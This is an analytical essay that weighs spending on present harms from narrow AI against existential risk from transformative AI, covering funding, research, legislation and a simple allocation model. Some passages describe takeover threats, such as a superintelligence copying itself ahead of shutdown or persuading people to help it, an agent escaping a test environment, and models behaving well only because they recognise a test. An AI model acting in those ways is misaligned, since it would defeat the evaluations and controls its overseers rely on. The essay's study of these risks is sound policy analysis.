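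If models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, the tests might catch only half of the real dangers. A reassuring result would then leave a 15% chance of danger, and the body should still take the measure. Since no result would change its decision, it gains nothing from the tests, and the figure for waiting is again 9.4 units.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to go away until it is already arriving, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. He also warns ministers against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like.

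Ord is probably right about dates, since forecasters still disagree after METR's study of Anthropic. But the waiting example depends on whether the danger is real, and people could learn a lot about that while the date stayed uncertain, as they did from the July break-in at Hugging Face.

But the most useful evidence about dangerous systems will probably come from systems close to being dangerous, and by then h may be much higher. If h rises from 6% to 20% as the evidence improves, the chance of a decisive answer needed to justify waiting rises from 8% to 31%.

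*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan, favours waiting for evidence on most risks, but not all. Under this "observe and mitigate" strategy, developers release a technology in stages, monitor it, and tighten safeguards when they find harm. The paper notes that premature regulation can backfire, and cites the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

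The company rejects that strategy for harms that could significantly damage humanity. It gives the example of Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by calculation.

The plan starts work on the severe risks that foreseeable systems could cause. It postpones those that need capabilities not yet on the horizon, because defences are easier to design once people know how a capability works. In April 2025, the postponed risks included those from superintelligence and from AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

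This is a sensible way to avoid wasted research, but it depends on AI progressing without large sudden jumps and on safety research keeping up. DeepMind's researchers admit that AI systems doing AI research could produce new capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. They propose using AI to speed up safety research too. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimated for well-specified tasks at Anthropic, a developer that used to review its postponed risks yearly should now review them at least every six months.

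### Checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe

Richards and colleagues expect several warnings because they think an AI could not cause extinction without first passing a series of checkpoints where people could still stop it. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. They could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, from mining to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. To kill people directly, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it.

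Others have made shorter versions of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is not to build one. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice the threat and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

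Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They doubt that the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons systems. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

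That reply relies on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. It applies less well to a system that is only somewhat better than people and still needs their factories. Richards and colleagues did consider that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it. They recommended public education and software like anti-phishing tools, which seems a weak defence against an AI much more persuasive than a human fraudster.

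Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then every developer would have to hold back. AI models have gained abilities that their makers did not predict, and experts may not agree that a new model is dangerous. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risk. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did so.

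There is newer evidence on both conditions. Outside inspections like METR's at Anthropic make danger easier to recognise, although METR could not publish much of its best evidence. Dario Amodei's call for slower development makes an agreement to hold back more likely, but it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

The checkpoints argument therefore shows that people will probably have chances to intervene, but it doesn't justify doing nothing until then. At each checkpoint they will need tests they trust, the legal power to stop a project, and some agreement with rival developers. These take years to create, so anyone relying on checkpoints has reason to start some work early.

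### Commitments that take effect at a set capability

Developers can decide in advance what they will do at a checkpoint. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take specific precautions if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. It might promise to restrict access to any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. To apply the commitment, the company works out how the capability could lead to harm, tests each new model for that capability, adds safeguards if the model has it, and then tries to break those safeguards.

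Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. The documents differ in which risks they cover, which capabilities trigger a response, and what the company must then do.

Such a commitment can keep much of the value of waiting without the usual danger of acting too late. Suppose the body in the earlier example spends 1 unit now on preparation, and the other 9 only if a warning shows that the danger is real. Because of the preparation, the measure can then take effect immediately. If the warning always came in time and nobody ignored it, the plan would gain 0.2 × 91 − 1 = 17.2 units, compared with 10 for taking the whole measure now and 16.9 for waiting a year and then knowing for certain.

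In practice, a warning can come too late, and a company can break its promise. Assuming no false alarms, the plan is better than acting now only if there is at least a 60% chance that the warning comes in time and the company keeps its promise. If there is an 80% chance of a timely warning and a 70% chance that the company then acts, the combined chance is 56% and the plan gains only 9.2 units, so the full measure should begin now.

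The wording of a commitment determines what a company must do when test results are unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* describes some rules that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If a test can't settle whether a model is dangerous, a company may release it as usual under the first kind of rule but has to hold it back under the second. In 2025, several companies took a middle course by releasing new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is encouraging that they did not wait for proof of danger, but adding safeguards is also much cheaper than withholding a product.

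A company is least likely to keep such a promise when keeping it would hurt its business most. Delaying a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the company can change a commitment it set for itself. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, with little evidence of how well it worked, though a few jurisdictions had started to make parts of it legally binding. If a law raised the chance that the company acts on a warning from 70% to 90%, the plan in the example would gain 12.1 units instead of 9.2, and waiting for the warning would again be better than taking the full measure now.

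## Whether attention to one takes from the other

A law that makes AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities can take a legislature months to write. People who put present harms first worry that legislators would otherwise have spent those months on welfare algorithms or face recognition. Their distraction argument is that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from present harms. If they are right, warning people about transformative AI reduces work on present harms, an effect the earlier calculations left out.

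Whether attention to transformative AI reduces attention to the harms of narrow AI, or the reverse, is a question of cause and effect, so evidence can help answer it. The answer may differ between newspaper readers, foundations and parliaments.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues collected the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts and rebuilt it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

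- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the debate about AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at AI systems that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

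Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the alarm. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a more political version of the complaint, arguing that wealthy groups in the global North use the existential framing to justify more investment while ignoring people who already suffer, such as those affected by misinformation in Kenya. That may describe some investors' motives, but it doesn't show that they would have invested less without the warnings.

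Executives are prominent in the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing dangers down. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they blame the profit motive for this.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, a present fault that was embarrassing the company. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since fear tends to make voters want more of it. They concede that a company could cause some distraction if it talked only about abstract future systems and played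 down current harms. But companies can also argue that talk of the future distracts from current problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a law could regulate only future capabilities, but they don't think politicians have done this.

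They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, while someone worried about existential risk may think this would do nothing to reduce that risk. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that safety, fairness and privacy can also conflict within a model. A developer can face this problem even with an unlimited budget.

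They conclude overall that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 pause letter, so their argument deserves checking. It has two weaknesses. Critics don't need all four effects, because one large one would be enough. The reconstruction also leaves out a simpler mechanism, which Richards and colleagues described in their essay on extinction risk. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so one subject could crowd out another even if no executive or politician intended it.

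Some defenders of existential-risk talk argue that the danger deserves attention even if this takes attention from other problems. Price (2023) wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* in reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the human species.

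This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop the subject entirely. It doesn't show that attention to one problem takes nothing from another, and Price accepts that time and money are limited. By such a low standard, many unlikely catastrophes would deserve attention, and they would compete for it with each other and with present harms.

Warnings about transformative AI can distract from work on narrow systems and still do more good than harm. Suppose the warnings make that work a tenth less effective, so a fix that used to prevent 3 units of harm a year now prevents 2.7. In the running example, the expected yearly loss from transformative AI is 600 units times p, so the warnings make up for the lost 0.3 units if they lower p by 0.05 percentage points, from 5% to 4.95%. People who agree about the size of the distraction may still disagree about whether the warnings lower p that much.

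### What people think after reading the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK).

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. The second read about AI's immediate dangers, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

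Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

The existential headlines did change people's views. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

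| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the first, +0.18, is statistically significant after adjustment for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The fall of 0.42 points is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly misses significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third study did not reproduce this fall, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

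In the third study, people also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This was true whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* draws too strong a conclusion when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

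The experiments can't show how institutions divide their attention. A participant can rate both kinds of harm higher, but a minister with time for one AI bill this year has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading the news for years. And Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group read, so they couldn't test whether editors who run a story about extinction will leave out one about a welfare algorithm, which is part of the worry.

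*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people treating AI systems as human, draws the same distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

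Campaigners may even have a reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. Concern about AI rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which itself tries to raise public concern about AI. If their advice is sound, someone who cares mainly about extinction should still spend much of her time talking about nearer harms. But she would probably choose the harms that move voters, which might not include a biased hospital algorithm.

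### Searches and philanthropic money

In 2023, Grunewald made the first attempt to check the claim against data on institutions. He looked at policy, internet searches and funding after that spring's open letters. Biden's executive order dealt with many present harms, though three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit concerned catastrophic dangers. Searches for AI ethics topics mostly held steady or rose. In Grunewald's statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his findings for part of their case.

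Work on AI's present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to such work.

Grunewald, whose own work is closer to the existential-risk side, called each kind of evidence weak on its own. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so grants made in 2023 could not show much about how a change in public debate would affect funding. President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had served as the policy evidence, in January 2025, ending its provisions on bias and on dangerous models at the same time.

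Funding for AI safety has grown sharply since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million was for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

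Other funders are growing too. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, with Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025, add up to about $500 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these estimates are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Some of the money will go to nearer harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme.

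The largest comparable effort on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that started in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, its members will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. That averages $100 million a year, less than the single grant to Resolution.

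The coalition's shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in awards, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, the climate and government. The other $10 million was for a later open call. The members also make their own grants. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes the foundation's $2 million grant to AI Now for its work on national security.

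These totals leave out spending by governments, universities and companies, so they don't give the full ratio between the two kinds of work. Within philanthropy, funding for AI safety is probably many times larger than funding for work on the harms of narrow AI, and is probably growing much faster.

But a cause can receive a smaller share of the money and still receive more of it. Suppose donors give 100 units to AI problems, split equally between transformative AI and narrow systems. Then alarm about transformative AI brings in new donors, the total rises to 200, and 70 units go to work on narrow systems. That work's share has dropped from 50% to 35%, but its funding has grown by 20 units. Something like this seems to have happened in American philanthropy, since the pledge for present harms grew from more than $200 million in 2023 to $500 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because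 the earlier pledge had no end date.

The two causes also have mostly different donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If it became less worried about AI, it would probably spend more on those causes before it paid for audits of welfare-benefits software. It attributes its expansion mainly to shorter AI timelines, and it is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare this year.

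Competition for people is harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to attract top talent. A young computer scientist equally interested in auditing credit scores and studying deceptive models will find more and better-paid jobs in the second field. A foundation that works on present harms could then fund fewer good researchers with the same budget.

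### Research papers

AI ethics did not become a smaller part of the field as safety grew, as would be expected if existential risk were drawing researchers away from present harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers accepted at major AI conferences and found that safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and because the conferences were growing, its count rose from 318 papers to 1,213. Safety overtook ethics only in 2025.

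Safety therefore gained its share mostly from other subjects. The steepest rise, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, came soon after ChatGPT and the open letters, and ethics kept its place then too.

This is fairly good evidence against large-scale displacement, but it can't show what would have happened without the safety boom. Public interest in AI soared after 2022, and ethics might otherwise have grown to 10% of all papers. The balance also differs between conferences, which the overall figure doesn't show. Mainstream conferences in 2025 had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, while the rest of the ethics papers appeared at three specialist conferences that safety researchers rarely use. A student who follows only the mainstream conferences therefore sees about 50% more papers on safety than on ethics.

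*Whose Safety?* is mainly about research on racial harm, which grew from 17 papers to 69 but stayed at 5–7% of ethics research. Only 24 papers in 2025 named Black or African-diaspora communities. At the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. Safety research has not taken up racial harm as the field has grown. That is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but it doesn't show that research on racial harm lost researchers.

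Few researchers in AI safety or AI ethics collaborate with people from the other field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. A small number of authors provided most of the links between the two. Because the fields are so separate, safety has probably grown more by recruiting newcomers than by converting established ethics researchers. If so, any competition between the fields would be mainly for students and might take years to affect the number of papers.

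### Laws in the EU, the UK and California

The European Union may seem the best example of attention to advanced AI distracting from the harms of narrow systems. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes the most advanced systems. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses benefit claims, had been due to start that month. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

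The Commission said it proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. European standards organisations write those standards, while the Commission's AI Office oversaw the code of practice for general-purpose models, so work on one did not obviously take staff from the other.

Industry pressure is another likely cause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were complicated and would make Europe less competitive. They also wanted a delay for general-purpose models, but the duties on their developers started on schedule a month later and were already in force when the Commission proposed its changes.

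The two sets of rules also don't correspond exactly to present and existential harm. HaystackID's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* notes that developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have additional safety duties. The first part of the AI Act to take effect, in February 2025, banned uses of AI such as social scoring and the mass collection of face images from the internet.

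Talk of extreme risks may have helped to get the safety duties for the largest models into the Act in 2023. There is no good evidence that it delayed the rules on harms from narrow systems, and the late standards and the companies' lobbying explain that delay well enough.

The British case supports the distraction argument more. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's main public body for testing advanced AI therefore gave up work on bias, which matters a great deal to people who put present harms first.

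Talk of existential risk played some part in this, because the institute grew out of the government's alarm about advanced AI in 2023. But Kyle's stated reasons were national security and economic growth, and the institute's new name left out the word "safety". The new remit also included present harms, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI, including to commit fraud and make sexual images of children.

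British politicians had also heard the distraction argument before they made this change. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it named were cyber-attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The first two are in the institute's new remit. A government can apparently neglect bias because it concentrates on other present harms.

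California enacted both kinds of law within a few weeks. On 29 September 2025 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In October he signed laws on pornographic deepfakes and on companion chatbots, which must have procedures for users who talk about suicide.

Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. He had said much the same about the catastrophic-risk bill he vetoed in 2024, when he worried about the cost to AI companies and the effect on innovation. This similarity suggests that the workplace bill did not fail because catastrophic risk drew attention away from it, even though the law on catastrophic risk survived.

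That earlier veto shows a kind of distraction in the opposite direction, because concern about narrower systems became a reason to reject a bill on catastrophic risk. Newsom argued that the 2024 bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. He did not sign a replacement until a year later.

American states have mostly legislated on present harms. By the end of 2025, only California and New York had enacted laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from the most capable models, while dozens of states had laws on sexual or political deepfakes. The number of laws is a poor measure of how strict they are, and a deepfake bill is much easier to pass than one on hiring software. Still, if existential risk had dominated state legislatures' agendas, more than two states would probably have passed a law about it.

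State lawmakers working on either problem now face the same opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered an obstacle to American leadership in AI. His order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but the same legal arguments could apply to California's law on catastrophic risk.

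## Dividing money and effort between the two

A public body doesn't have to divide its whole AI budget between narrow systems and transformative AI, because some measures help with both. For example, a single regulator could collect reports of a welfare algorithm that accuses innocent families and of an AI agent that escapes from a test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety research share concerns about transparency, weak governance and reproducibility.

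### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reporting rules require organisations to tell a regulator when their AI systems fail. If one welfare agency reported that its software was flagging families who owed nothing, the regulator could warn every other agency using the same product. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped from a test environment, rival developers could look for the same gap in their own tests. But the regulator would have to handle the two reports differently. Publishing the welfare agency's report would help wrongly accused families find out what had happened to them, while publishing exactly how an agent escaped could help an attacker.

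Audits overlap less in their content. An auditor of a welfare algorithm compares its decisions with the facts and checks whether some groups suffer more errors than others. An auditor of an advanced model might test whether it can help someone build a weapon. Both auditors need independence and a legal right to examine the system. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic outputs, how easily people can manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information it contains. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends investing in open-source tools for red teaming and for monitoring models after release, so that smaller developers and regulators can do this work too.

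Liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, which gives it a reason to test the product first. This works well for harms like a wrongful arrest, because the victim can sue and the defendant can usually afford the damages. It works poorly for a catastrophe, which in the running example causes a loss of 10,000 units. A developer with assets of 100 units could pay at most 1% of that, and there might be no court left to hear the case.

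Insurance can cover some losses that a single company can't. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists insurance, law and direct government intervention as ways societies have dealt with risk. But insurers also avoid the largest losses. Lloyd's of London, for example, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Liability probably helps most against a catastrophe indirectly, if paying for small accidents makes developers more careful before a large one.

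Tokson and colleagues want oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life: design, training, deployment and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A check at one stage can miss a fault that enters at another. Amazon's hiring algorithm learned from past hiring data to favour men, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards that a model had when it passed its tests. An article in Lawfare draws a similar comparison with aviation, where the regulator approves a new aeroplane and other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

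Tokson and colleagues also expect a law against present harms to make later rules easier, since lawmakers can amend an existing law instead of writing a new one. The EU's experience only partly supports this, because the EU put both sets of rules in one AI Act and still postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

### Present harms that raise existential risk

Some work on narrow systems could reduce existential risk without anyone intending it to. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI can act as a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might not end humanity itself but could push countries to build or use worse weapons. They describe several pathways:

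- Social media algorithms that promote anger and falsehoods leave the public more divided and less informed. Governments then find it harder to pass laws against large dangers, and people are less likely to cooperate in a pandemic.
- Competition over AI raises tension between states. That could lead developers to neglect safety, make nuclear or biological war more likely, and divert money from other dangers.
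- Face recognition and other surveillance tools could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. If it became permanent and worldwide, this would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.
- Technology companies that become rich enough to shape regulation can weaken a government's response to many dangers.

None of these pathways requires AI more capable than what existed in 2022. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that tension between states matters most, because in their diagram it affects five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They call such comparisons speculative and give no probabilities. The number of links is also a poor guide to importance, since one strong link can matter more than five weak ones.

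The argument also covers only some harms from narrow systems. It applies to disinformation and mass surveillance, but not to a false debt notice sent to an Australian student, unless rights violations erode democracy in the way Loi and colleagues suggest.

In the running example, the expected loss from transformative AI is 600 units a year times the chance of catastrophe (p). If a fix prevents 3 units of narrow-system harm a year and also lowers p by 0.01 percentage points, the indirect benefit is 0.06 units a year, or 2% of the direct one. To double the value of the fix, the indirect effect would have to lower p by half a percentage point. The example leaves out nuclear war and pandemics, where a better-informed public might help more. Even so, the indirect benefits are a better reason to choose disinformation over another narrow-system harm than to move money away from transformative AI.

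### Resilience without the existential-risk premise

Resilience is the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that governments should invest heavily in resilience instead of relying on control over which models companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at installing fixes. Society did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers because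 defenders knew their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change was painful and that AI could give attackers the advantage again for a while. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences before that happens.

Resilience measures can stop a biological attack even after the attacker has obtained information from an AI model, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, authorities can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can test these checks for weaknesses. These measures also help against attackers who never used AI.

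In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the world underinvests in resilience, even leaving superintelligence aside. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them.

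A rough calculation supports their complaint. At $2 for each of 8 billion people, preparation would cost $16 billion a year. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance each year of killing 65 million people, and preparation halved the deaths, preparation would save an average of 325,000 lives a year, at about $50,000 each. The 1% and the halving are invented, but even if both were ten times too high, preparation would still cost less per life than $7 million, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for a life.

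*AI as Normal Technology* suggests that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preventing one. Resilience also requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Concern about foreign competition may win support for resilience from some politicians whom neither safety argument has persuaded. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

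Resilience helps with both kinds of harm because a hospital with tested backups can keep treating patients whether a criminal or an escaped AI agent attacked it. It is less clear how much resilience would help against a system far more capable than its defenders. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls other resilience efforts "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and asks for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Dismissing those efforts goes too far, because even someone who thinks extinction more likely than not should want hospitals to work if humanity survives, and better defences might make survival more likely. But a government that believed p was above 50% would be right not to rely on resilience alone.

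### Where the two aims conflict

Releasing models openly causes a conflict that no audit can remove. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Someone who fears that the next model could escape control or help people make weapons has good reason to oppose releasing it openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the powers a government would need to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation. It would have to restrict open-weight models and probably also access to models on companies' own servers. They estimated in May 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so the restrictions would have to keep tightening. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.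 One precedent they cite is the US government's attempt to control encryption software. Officials argued that encryption would help criminals, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

The encryption precedent supports caution about sweeping controls, but encryption could never have taken over from humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a delay of a few months is worth more if people use it to repair vulnerable systems, so they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure.

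Open release also divides people who care mainly about present harms. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without the developer's permission, but offenders can adapt it to make sexual images of a particular child. Tokson and colleagues count it as an advantage that laws against immediate harms might discourage open-source development, while Narayanan and Kapoor would count that as a disadvantage. Both sets of aims are compatible with audits and transparency, so people can agree on much of an AI bill and still disagree about its treatment of open models.

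Privacy can conflict with safety in a similar way. A company that monitors what its users ask might catch someone planning a biological attack, but the same monitoring could become the kind of surveillance that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear.

The conflict over evaluators' time is simpler, because the same people can't do two jobs at once. Suppose an agency has 12 evaluators, and in three months two can check a welfare algorithm or eight can assess an advanced model. The agency could check six welfare algorithms, or assess one advanced model and check two algorithms. Assessing an advanced model therefore means four fewer welfare checks. The real number may be lower, because specialists are only partly interchangeable. More money would help eventually, but training evaluators takes time.

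### Where the next unit should go

Sætra and Danaher suggest treating these choices as ordinary risk management. They place AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, where bias is extremely likely but less severe than extinction, which is very severe but unlikely. Each risk then gets a proportionate response, which may include tolerating it for now. Similarly, a chemical company guards against spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business.

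The grid is a good reason to consider both kinds of harm, but it doesn't show how much money each should get. To decide that, a funder needs to compare marginal returns, the good the next dollar would do, rather than the size of each problem. The first few grants in a field usually go to the best people and projects. Later grants go to weaker ones, so after enough grants to the larger problem, the next dollar can do more good on the smaller one.

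A simple way to model this is with logarithmic returns, where every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from 10 to 20 units helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The good done by the next unit is proportional to the stakes divided by the amount already spent.

The stakes here are the expected loss multiplied by how much of it a doubling of spending would prevent. In the running example, the expected yearly loss is 30 units from transformative AI and 10 from narrow systems. If a doubling prevents the same share of each, the stakes ratio is 3 to 1. A society with 100 units that spends x of them on transformative AI should move money until the next unit does equal good in both places:

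3/x = 1/(100 − x), so x = 75

It should therefore spend 75 units on transformative AI and 25 on narrow systems. At that split, the next unit has the same return in both areas, 0.04 (3/75 for transformative AI and 1/25 for narrow systems).

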